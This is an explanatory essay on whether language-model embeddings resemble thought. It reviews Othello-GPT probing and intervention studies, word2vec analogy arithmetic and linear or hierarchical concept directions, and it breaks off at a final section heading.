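# Whether a language model's vector embeddings are abstract representations comparable to thought

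## What embeddings are, and what would make them comparable to thought

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every word that might come next. It first turns the words it is given into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, often several thousand numbers long. Everything it does between the prompt and the reply is arithmetic on these lists. Engineers call the vectors embeddings because they place words as points in a space with many dimensions. Words with related meanings tend to lie close together in this space.

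Many philosophers and psychologists also describe thinking as work on internal representations, which are states inside a thinker that stand for things outside it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls it reasonably uncontroversial that human planning, reasoning and language use depend on such states. Whether a language model has them is much more contested. Some hold that its vectors play the same kind of role, while others hold that the models rely on memorization and a sophisticated form of table look-up, so that the vectors record little more than which words occur together.

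### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain the design in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* using the prompt "The cat sat on the".

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. This prompt yields five. The model stores a large table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it fetches the five rows it needs. Each row is the embedding of its token in the strict sense. The row for "cat" is the same in every sentence and contains no trace of the "The" in front of it. (Information about word order enters by a separate route.)

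The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, only the attention part moves information between positions. For the position of "sat", it takes a weighted mix of information from "The", "cat" and "sat" itself, never from later words, and adds the result to the vector at "sat". That vector can now carry the information that a cat did the sitting. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately and adds its own result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as a sum:

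h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

The running total h at each position is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation. Each layer adds to the stream, so it can remove earlier information only by adding something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, here the second "the", and multiplies it by another table to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only three words, with scores of 3 for "mat", 1 for "banana" and 0 for "aardvark", the probabilities would be 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats the procedure.

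Nobody decides what these numbers mean. Training starts from random values and gradually adjusts them, over vast amounts of text, to make the model better at predicting the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this process does not directly reward a model for representing the world, or for representing it accurately. If its vectors do carry information about the world, it is because that information helped to predict words.

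### Three things called embeddings

People use the word "embedding" for at least three different objects, and an answer for one of them need not hold for the others.

The first is the row in the fixed table. The row for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money, so at best it encodes something like a dictionary entry, rather than a claim that could be true or false.

The second kind of embedding is the activation, which most of the dispute is about. Goldstein and Levinstein call activations contextual embeddings and hypothesize that they refer to objects in the world and have truth conditions. An activation can reflect the sentence so far, and later layers compute with it.

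The third is the sentence vector that search systems use. A model built for search condenses a whole passage into one vector, for instance by averaging the activations at all its tokens. The system ranks stored passages by how close their vectors are to the query's vector. Such a vector may summarize an entire statement, but the system usually only compares it with other vectors, so it has little chance to play a part in reasoning.

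The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "cat" is (3, 4), "dog" is (4, 3) and "Tuesday" is (−4, 3), and each has length 5. For "cat" and "dog" the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For "cat" and "Tuesday" it is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. The vector (6, 8) has a cosine of 1 with "cat" because cosine does not depend on length. Cosine also reduces the relation between two vectors to one number, which does not show what they have in common.

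### Six tests

Closeness alone is therefore weak evidence of anything like thought. Six further questions better distinguish a vector that only correlates with something from one that functions as a thought does. They come from different traditions, and hardly anyone would insist on all of them.

One test is whether the vector carries *information* about something. To think about Toronto from elsewhere, a person needs some inner stand-in for it, and a stand-in that varied independently of the city would be useless. Yetman uses the standard measure, mutual information, which is how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Many things carry information in this sense, as smoke does about fire, so few people treat this test as sufficient.

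One criterion is whether the model uses the information in its embeddings. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers for a similar reason, since a thought is supposed to help explain what the thinker does next.

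*An embedding comparable to thought would be independent of particular words.* A French speaker and an English speaker can think the same thing about snow, and people often remember what they heard long after they have forgotten the wording. A vector that changed completely whenever the wording did would be a record of the wording.

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but express different thoughts. To tell them apart, a thinker has to keep track of which animal does the chasing. Researchers call this matching of parts to roles binding. The need for it led Fodor to propose a language of thought, made of sentence-like mental representations with reusable parts.

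Thinking, unlike free association, includes inference, in which one thought supports the next. For example, "It is raining" and "the washing is outside" together give a reason to believe that the washing is getting wet. In free association, the word "salt" may bring "pepper" to mind without giving any reason to believe anything about pepper.

People can use a single belief in many tasks. Someone who believes that the shop closes at six may hurry, phone ahead or put off the errand, depending on what else they want and believe. A reflex links one stimulus to one response. Information that only one routine can use looks more like part of a reflex than like a belief.

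Passing all six would not show that a system is conscious. Yetman models representation on the cognitive map and the parse tree (a diagram of a sentence's grammar), both of which people use without being aware of them.

### Othello-GPT: reading a board out of a model

For the first two tests, an experimenter needs a fact to look for inside a model, preferably one they know for certain. Board games provide such facts. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello.

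Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color several times in a game, so anyone who has only the list of moves must work out what the board looks like.

Othello-GPT had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four center squares start out full). It had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Nobody gave it the rules, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board or that C4 lies next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games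 that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made an illegal prediction just 0.02% of the time.

The researchers used probes to test whether the model kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts some property, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can train the probe on many examples and then score it on new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a total for each possible answer by multiplying each of the activation's 512 numbers by a learned weight and adding the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer of the model. Probes with one extra layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, brought the error rate down to 1.7%. When these probes were trained on a network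 with random weights, their error rate never fell below about 25%.

But a good score could mean either that the model computed the state of the board, or that it stored only the list of moves and the probe learned enough Othello to compute the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern particularly about more powerful probes. The poor scores on the random network are evidence against the second explanation, but they do not rule it out.

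An intervention can show more, because it tests how changing an activation while the model is running affects the output. Li and colleagues gave the model part of a game and let it compute up to a middle layer. They then adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe classified one chosen disc as the opposite color. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also use the unchanged activations from earlier moves. Finally, they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

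Over 1,000 such cases, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.68 without the adjustment. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the adjustment and 2.59 without it. Training could not have prepared the model for those positions. It is hard to see how the adjustment could produce the right moves for an impossible board unless the model used the adjusted values as information about a board.

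The linear probes scored poorly because of the labels. Othello-GPT predicts black's move at one step and white's at the next, so in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of whoever moves next. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with black and white as the labels. The information had been available in a simple form all along, but the first team had looked for it using a human player's labels.

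Editing also became simpler, because each label on each square now had a direction, a line in the vector space along which activations vary with that one fact. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02. This is some of the clearest evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions that can be added together.

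### What work of 2025 and 2026 adds and disputes

Probe scores look less impressive once one asks how much of the answer was already plain in the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures each score against a floor, which is the accuracy that a simple description of the input achieves without the model. For Othello the description records which player placed each disc and ignores all the flips. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. The figure that matters is then the share of the gap that the probe closes:

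(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With black and white labels, the floor is 0.80, the score someone could get without knowing about flipping. The linear probe scores only 0.74, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks the board. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe reaches 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The later finding therefore holds up on the flips, the part of the game that takes some working out.

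The result also extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. Probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how the information is organized, so they compared the models with one another instead. They looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to another's and reported matches of up to 99%. The models' skill at the game was more limited than that figure might suggest. With the full set of random games, all seven made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but between about 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

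Othello allows a similar test of independence from words, because the squares can be renamed without changing the game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one model on a mixture of ordinary games and games with scrambled square names. They then compared the directions that probes found for the same board facts in the two versions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.03, as if the two sets of directions were unrelated. After a single rotation of the whole space, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. They also applied one such rotation to the model's activations in the middle of an ordinary game, and at every layer except the last, the model went on to predict the correct moves under the scrambled names.

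They conclude that the structure is abstract and does not depend on surface tokens. That seems right about the structure but less clearly right about the vectors, because the same board produces different activations under the two sets of names, and someone has to supply the rotation between them. The thoughts of two people who think the same thing in different languages may be related in a similar way, or more closely.

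On parts in roles, a list of separate directions is an unpromising start. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, which makes 192 directions, and nothing in the list itself shows that "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to use shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and it converts an activation into a table B that ties them together. The score for square s being in state c is

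r(s) · B · f(c)

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of the 98,304 that the separate linear probes need. When Lee and colleagues swapped the state of one square in the table and translated the change back into an activation, the model produced the expected new moves with almost no errors. The probe will always find parts of some kind because of how it is designed, so its accuracy alone would prove little. Its smaller size and the successful edits are better evidence that the model encodes "mine" in a common way across squares. The roles are still very simple. Squares hold discs and never the reverse, so nothing here corresponds to swapping the cats and the dogs.

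*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the model first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. If the model always worked this way, the second step would at least resemble inference, because the position of the discs and the rules together support the conclusion that a move is legal. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. This happens more often as the game nears its end. They suspect that the model relies on shortcuts when few squares remain and most of them are legal. Even then, the board remains one of several routes to the answer, since editing it late in the game still redirected the moves (0.112 errors, against 1.988 without the edit).

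More recently, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules themselves. Linear probes on the activations could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and moving out of turn. Cao and colleagues have not yet edited the directions the probes found to see whether the model's moves change, so the result shows that the activations contain this information but not whether the model uses it.

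The sharpest disagreement is about the last test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a model that has learned the board should use that knowledge when it learns something new. They created tasks that randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, trained Othello models briefly on a few examples, and tested how the models extended the labels to other games. A model that uses the board should give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without the Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game hadn't improved the first score and had lowered the second.

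Vafa and colleagues also found that the models tended to treat different boards as the same when those boards allowed the same next moves. When the team trained models to write out the board, the boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the true board. The team's view is that the models recover just enough of the board to do the task they were trained for.

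The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues cite Vafa's earlier result on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. That version could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not do this.

These findings are consistent with the interventions, which show that the model uses board information to choose moves. The new tasks show that it uses this information for little else. That is a serious shortfall if thoughts are supposed to be available for many purposes, but it is roughly what one would expect from a network trained on only one task involving a board. By contrast, a model trained on ordinary text has to use what it encodes about cats to predict many kinds of writing, including stories, veterinary advice and crossword clues.

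## Relations between words as vector differences: king, man, woman and queen

Word2vec, a program that researchers at Google described in 2013, also learns from ordinary text, but it produces only a table of embeddings in the strict sense, with one fixed vector per word. The table became well known because the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

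If the vector difference from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the one from "king" to "queen", the four words form an approximate parallelogram. The difference then encodes a relation that can be applied to other pairs of words. This would be a modest kind of abstraction, since the relation would not belong to any particular pair.

The idea of representing relations as vector differences is older than word2vec. In 1973, David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space, and that a person completes "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*). Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported the result for "king" and "queen" in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, using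 vectors from an earlier kind of network. Word2vec learned such vectors with much less computation.

### Learning a word from its neighbors

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) describe two versions of the program. Continuous bag-of-words predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it. It averages their vectors, so their order makes no difference. Skip-gram uses one word to predict the words up to ten places away on either side, sampling the distant ones less often.

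"Cat" and "dog" both appear near "vet", "fur" and "fed", so a vector that predicts the neighbors of one will do fairly well for the other, and training brings their vectors close together. Unlike a transformer, word2vec has no stack of layers between its table of vectors and its prediction. This simplicity let Mikolov and colleagues train it on six billion words of news.

They then wrote a test of 19,544 analogy questions. Five types of question concern meaning, including capitals, currencies, and male and female relatives, and nine concern grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. The pairs Athens–Greece and Oslo–Norway, for example, give the question "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" For each question the team computed

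x = v(Greece) − v(Athens) + v(Oslo)

and took as the answer the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with x. They left the three words in the question out of the search. Only the exact word counted as correct, so a synonym was a mistake.

The best skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 numbers each, correctly answered 66.1% of the questions about meaning and 65.1% of those about grammar. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of up to a million words would score almost zero. Some wrong answers from a smaller version were still related to the right ones. Given copper and its symbol Cu, it matched uranium with "plutonium", a similar element rather than a symbol. Given Japan and sushi, it matched France with "tapas", a food from the wrong country.

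### Why the differences line up

Nothing in the training procedure rewards parallelograms, so they must come from the text. The relevant statistic is how often two words occur near each other compared with what chance would produce:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the probability of words i and j occurring together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M = 2 means that the words occur together twice as often as chance predicts. The logarithm of M is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that a common version of skip-gram in effect compresses a table of these logarithms, shifted by a constant, by looking for vectors whose products reproduce the table.

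*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a table contains parallelograms. In their model, a word is a set of yes/no attributes, such as royal or not royal and masculine or feminine. Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. In the simplest case, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1, and M is multiplied by 1 + s if two words share the attribute's value and by 1 − s if they differ.

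Four words and two attributes are enough to see how this works. Let the first coordinate be 1 for royal and −1 for common, and the second 1 for male and −1 for female:

- king = (1, 1)
- queen = (1, −1)
- man = (−1, 1)
- woman = (−1, −1)

Then king − man + woman = (1 + 1 − 1, 1 − 1 − 1) = (1, −1), which is queen.

This only shows that the arithmetic works for someone who already has the coordinates. Word2vec has only text, so the coordinates have to be recoverable from counts. Suppose that a tiny language consists of these four words, all equally common, and that royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. In a sample of 1,600 neighboring pairs, chance alone would put 100 in each of the 16 cells of the table. King and queen share royalty but differ in gender, so their cell holds 100 × 1.6 × 0.8 = 128. The full table is:

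| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 192 | 128 | 48 | 32 |
| queen | 128 | 192 | 32 | 48 |
| man | 48 | 32 | 192 | 128 |
| woman | 32 | 48 | 128 | 192 |

Dividing each count by 100 gives M, and taking natural logarithms turns the row for "king" into 0.65, 0.25, −0.73 and −1.14. The next step is to find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word. Multiplying the table by it gives the same list scaled by a single factor, called the eigenvalue.

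Multiplying the row for "king" by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), entry by entry, and adding the results gives 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.73 + 1.14 = 2.77. The row for "queen" also gives 2.77, and the rows for "man" and "woman" give −2.77. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 2.77, and that pattern is exactly the list of royalty coordinates. The same calculation multiplies the list of gender coordinates, (1, −1, 1, −1), by 0.81. There is also a constant pattern, which has the same value for all four words and so doesn't affect the analogy.

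A computer can find these patterns from the counts alone, although a person has to recognize one as royalty and the other as gender. Multiplying each pattern by half the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embeddings. King is then at (0.83, 0.45), queen at (0.83, −0.45), man at (−0.83, 0.45) and woman at (−0.83, −0.45). The four words now form a rectangle instead of a square because royalty affects the counts more than gender does, but king minus man plus woman still equals queen exactly.

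### Four regularities in real embeddings

Korchinski and colleagues' model explains four observations about embeddings from real text. One is that the strongest eigenvectors of the table tend to correspond to recognizable aspects of meaning. This happens in the model because single attributes produce the strongest patterns and combinations of attributes produce weaker ones.

Analogies also become more accurate as the vectors get longer, up to a point. If the toy vectors keep only the constant and royalty patterns, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, and no arithmetic can separate them. Adding the gender pattern separates them. Once every attribute has its pattern, making the vectors longer doesn't improve the analogies further.

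Logarithms work better than the raw values of M. In the toy table, the raw values have an extra pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0.48. On this coordinate, king − man + woman equals 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but queen is at −1, so including the coordinate spoils the analogy. Taking logarithms turns the product of the two attributes' effects into a sum, which removes the extra pattern. Korchinski and colleagues also found that logarithms work better for counts from Wikipedia.

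Surprisingly, analogies still largely work when the related words never appear in the same sentence of the training text. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, took a large collection of web text, deleted every sentence that contained both words of any pair in a relation, such as "king" and "queen", and trained word2vec again. Accuracy on family words fell only from 91.1% to 85.0%. Accuracy was still 69.8% when they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the family list, about 2.8 million sentences.

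In the model, eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. Pairs that differ only in gender fill just 256 of those cells, so "king" still occurs with many other masculine words and "queen" with many other feminine ones, and the gender pattern hardly changes.

But accuracy fell much more for some relations than for family words. On capitals of the world, it fell from 49.4% to 31.3%. Given Australia, Canberra and Spain, the retrained vectors ranked Barcelona and Valencia at the top and Madrid fifth. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors draw on features of individual words, such as being a busy European city. Such features are enough to find a large Spanish city, but not to identify the capital.

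The model is a strong candidate explanation, though simplified. Real languages do not have a word for every combination of attributes, but Korchinski and colleagues found that the parallelograms persisted when they kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise. They acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the approach to attributes that vary continuously. In a rival theory, analogies result from paraphrase relations among the four words, but Fournier and Dunbar (2021) found in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that real text does not contain the required paraphrases.

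### Objections to the analogy test

The method rarely works unless the search excludes the question's own words. When Linzen (2016) allowed any word as an answer in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest vector in 93% of cases was the word to which the difference had been added. For example, adding the difference from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" usually gives a result closest to "king" itself.

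Linzen also tried methods that ignore most of the question. Returning the nearest neighbor of the starting word solved 70% of the plurals, and moving in the opposite direction from the correct one still solved 45%. On such questions, the test mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana". Across all question types, however, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbor about 24%, so the difference vector does improve accuracy.

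Success varied from 13% to 90% depending on the relation, partly because some relations cannot be a fixed difference in any vector space. If adding a vector d turned "possible" into "impossible", adding d again would have to turn "impossible" back into "possible", which would require d to be zero. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) point out this problem with opposites in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. Similarly, a single difference could take both Chicago and Springfield exactly to Illinois only if the two cities had the same vector. Linzen's accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17% when he reversed the questions and asked for the city.

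Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the test is flawed but argue that the embeddings do encode relations. They replaced it with a comparison between true pairs and shuffled ones. If the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country, the steps from France to Paris and from China to Beijing should be more nearly parallel than steps between mismatched countries and capitals. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true steps are more alike in direction than two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the two groups separate perfectly. For word2vec they found:

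| Type of relation | Example | Usual analogy score | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | singular and plural | 69% | 0.85 |
| Word formation | adjective and adverb | 16% | 0.68 |
| Facts about the world | country and capital | 20% | 0.56 |
| Dictionary relations | synonyms and opposites | 6% | 0.54 |

Every score is above chance, so the parallelograms are not purely an artifact of the scoring. For facts about the world, though, the margin is small. The average cosine between steps was 0.198 for true pairs and 0.170 for shuffled ones. Most of the agreement in direction therefore arises because words of one kind, such as countries, occupy a different region from words of another kind, such as capitals. Adding the general country-to-capital step to "France" may well lead to "Paris" simply because "Paris" was already the capital nearest to "France". The near misses with Barcelona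 and Valencia fit this explanation.

A different objection is that people's sense of a relation may not behave like a difference between vectors. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked people to rate how alike the relations in two pairs of words were. The cosine similarity between difference vectors matched the ratings well for some relations, such as that between a farmer and a tractor, but failed completely for contrasts. The order of presentation also affected people's ratings, whereas the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. People who saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run" gave an average rating of 4.76 out of 7, and those who saw the pairs in the opposite order gave 2.36.

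Chen and colleagues suggest that a pair of words can have several relations, and that the pair people see first affects which relation they notice. A nurse is to a patient as a mother is to a baby, because one cares for the other. A mother is to a baby as a frog is to a tadpole, because one is the parent of the other. But a nurse is not to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. A single fixed vector difference between "mother" and "baby" has to represent both relations, whereas a person can attend to either.

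Liu and colleagues collected analogies that people and six large language models had completed, and asked other people to rate them. How closely an answer fit a parallelogram in GloVe, a table of word vectors much like word2vec's, predicted the raters' preferences better than its similarity to the analogy's third term did. Similarity was the better predictor of the full range of answers that people and models gave. Parallelograms seem to describe part of what makes an analogy good, even if nobody completes analogies by constructing parallelograms.

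### What the table encodes and who does the reasoning

Word vectors can carry information about gender or number even if, as some critics say, they record only which words occur together. People write differently about men and women, or about one thing and several, and these differences affect which words occur together. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, words occur together as they do because of their attributes, so a good summary of the co-occurrence counts is also a summary of the attributes. The vector arithmetic is good evidence that a vector can encode such features in separable parts, and that many words can share a part.

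The case that the model uses these relations is much weaker. Word2vec uses its vectors to predict neighboring words, which doesn't require analogies. In the analogy test, a person chooses the three words, decides what to add and subtract, excludes those three words as answers, and looks up the nearest remaining word. The same procedure returns an answer for king − Tuesday + banana, because every point in the space has a nearest word and nothing in the table of vectors marks the combination as meaningless.

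Getting "queen" from "king", "man" and "woman" is not an inference, because those words are not claims and so give no reason to believe a conclusion. Addition also ignores order, so the word vectors in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum.

A transformer also starts from a table of word vectors, but it then computes with them, so it could in principle do the arithmetic that an experimenter does with word2vec. Feucht and colleagues tried the arithmetic on activations from Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, and got the right word 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first filtered the activations through the parts of the model that copy word meanings from earlier text. The activations therefore contain the relations in a form that those parts could use, but this doesn't show that language models complete analogies this way. Liu and colleagues looked for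 parallelograms in the activations of four models and found little evidence that the models represent analogies as parallelograms. The fit to a parallelogram predicted people's ratings much less well in these models than in GloVe.

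## Categories and subcategories as directions: animal, mammal, dog

Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" isolates gender because the two words differ in little else. "Animal" has no such counterpart, so subtracting one word's vector from another's doesn't give a vector for being an animal. Much abstract thinking depends on such categories. For example, someone who learns that a tenrec is a mammal can conclude that it feeds its young on milk. Researchers had to define what it means for a model to have a direction for a concept before they could look for these categories inside one.

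### What counts as a direction for a concept

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) identifies three senses in which researchers had been using the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that differences between vectors, such as queen − king and woman − man, point in the same direction. The second is that a linear probe can read a concept from an activation, and the third is that adding a vector to an activation changes the concept in the output. The paper defines these senses and proves that they are connected under its definitions.

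The definitions concern the model's last step, which computes each token's score as λ · γ. Here λ is the final activation, which Park and colleagues call an embedding, and γ is the token's output vector, its row in the table used to compute the scores.

A concept, in their sense, is anything about the output that can vary on its own, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. Counterfactual pairs are words that differ only in that one respect. The model has a direction g for gender if the same g fits every pair:

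γ(queen) − γ(king) = a × g

γ(woman) − γ(man) = b × g

Here a and b can be any positive numbers. The link to probing then takes one line. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = a × (λ · g)

Multiplying an activation by g therefore measures how strongly the context favors the feminine word, as a linear probe for gender should. If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained on examples might partly detect French, but a direction built from word pairs would not.

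Steering adds a vector to λ. To steer from "king" towards "queen", the vector should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative probabilities of "King" and "king" or of "roi" and "king". Its dot product with g must therefore be positive, and its dot products with the directions for capital letters and for French must be zero. g itself may not meet the second condition, because it is not necessarily at right angles to those directions.

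### Why ordinary angles can mislead

Training fixes the scores, which are dot products, but not the angles between directions. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0), the direction for French is (0, 1) and the final activation is (2, 3). The activation's dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3. If gender stays at (1, 0) but French moves to (1, 1) and the activation moves to (2, 1), the dot products are still 2 and 3. The predictions are therefore the same, but the angle between gender and French has shrunk from 90 degrees to 45. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it favors neither version.

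Park and colleagues chose a principle to settle the angles: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. Gender and French meet this condition, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian do not, because one word cannot make both. Any dot product that respects the principle is a causal inner product, and they used this one:

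⟨a, b⟩ = a · (C⁻¹ b)

C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, a table of how widely the vocabulary spreads along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse compensates for uneven spread. If the vocabulary in the example was evenly spread at first, the move gives C the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹ the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1), computed with C⁻¹, is then 0, so gender and French are at right angles again. One can get the same result by rescaling the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions, which is called whitening, and then measuring ordinary angles.

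This choice assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. Even with this assumption, many inner products satisfy the principle, and Park and colleagues chose a simple one.

Park and colleagues tested whether concepts correspond to directions in Llama-2, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between counterfactual pairs (words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender) lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. Adding the steering vector for gender to the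 activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

The model computes its scores directly from the final activation, so editing that activation is bound to change some of them. The more informative result is that one vector shifted the intended concept and mostly left the others alone. This experiment does not test whether earlier layers compute with these directions.

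### From parent to child at a right angle

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to categories without opposites. It gave each category a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. In the whitened space, the dot product of the "animal" vector with a word's output vector should be the same positive number for every word that names an animal and zero for other words.

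Their main prediction concerns the step from a parent category to a child:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

The reasoning is that a change from "bird" to "mammal" should alter which kind of animal the output is about without altering whether it is about an animal. The child's vector should therefore keep the whole of the parent's vector and add something at right angles to it. Three invented coordinates show the effect:

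- animal = (1, 0, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1, 0)
- bird = (1, −1, 0)
- dog = (1, 1, 1)

The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with the "animal" vector is 0. The step from mammal to dog is (0, 0, 1), whose dot product with the "mammal" vector is also 0. The "animal" vector has a dot product of 1 with each of the vectors for mammal, bird and dog. The "mammal" vector has a dot product of 2 with dog and 0 with bird, so it separates mammals from birds.

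A set of sibling categories forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category at each corner. Three siblings make a triangle and four can make a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-3, using more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into kinds and subkinds. They found the right angles and the polytopes much as the theory predicted.

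The method covers only categories whose words are single tokens, and only the output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at activations inside the model. It uses linear maps to predict a parent category's activation at a later layer from the activation of a subcategory or member at an earlier layer. This also works for names of more than one token, such as Babe Ruth, whose parent category is "baseball player".

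### The same geometry for nonsense

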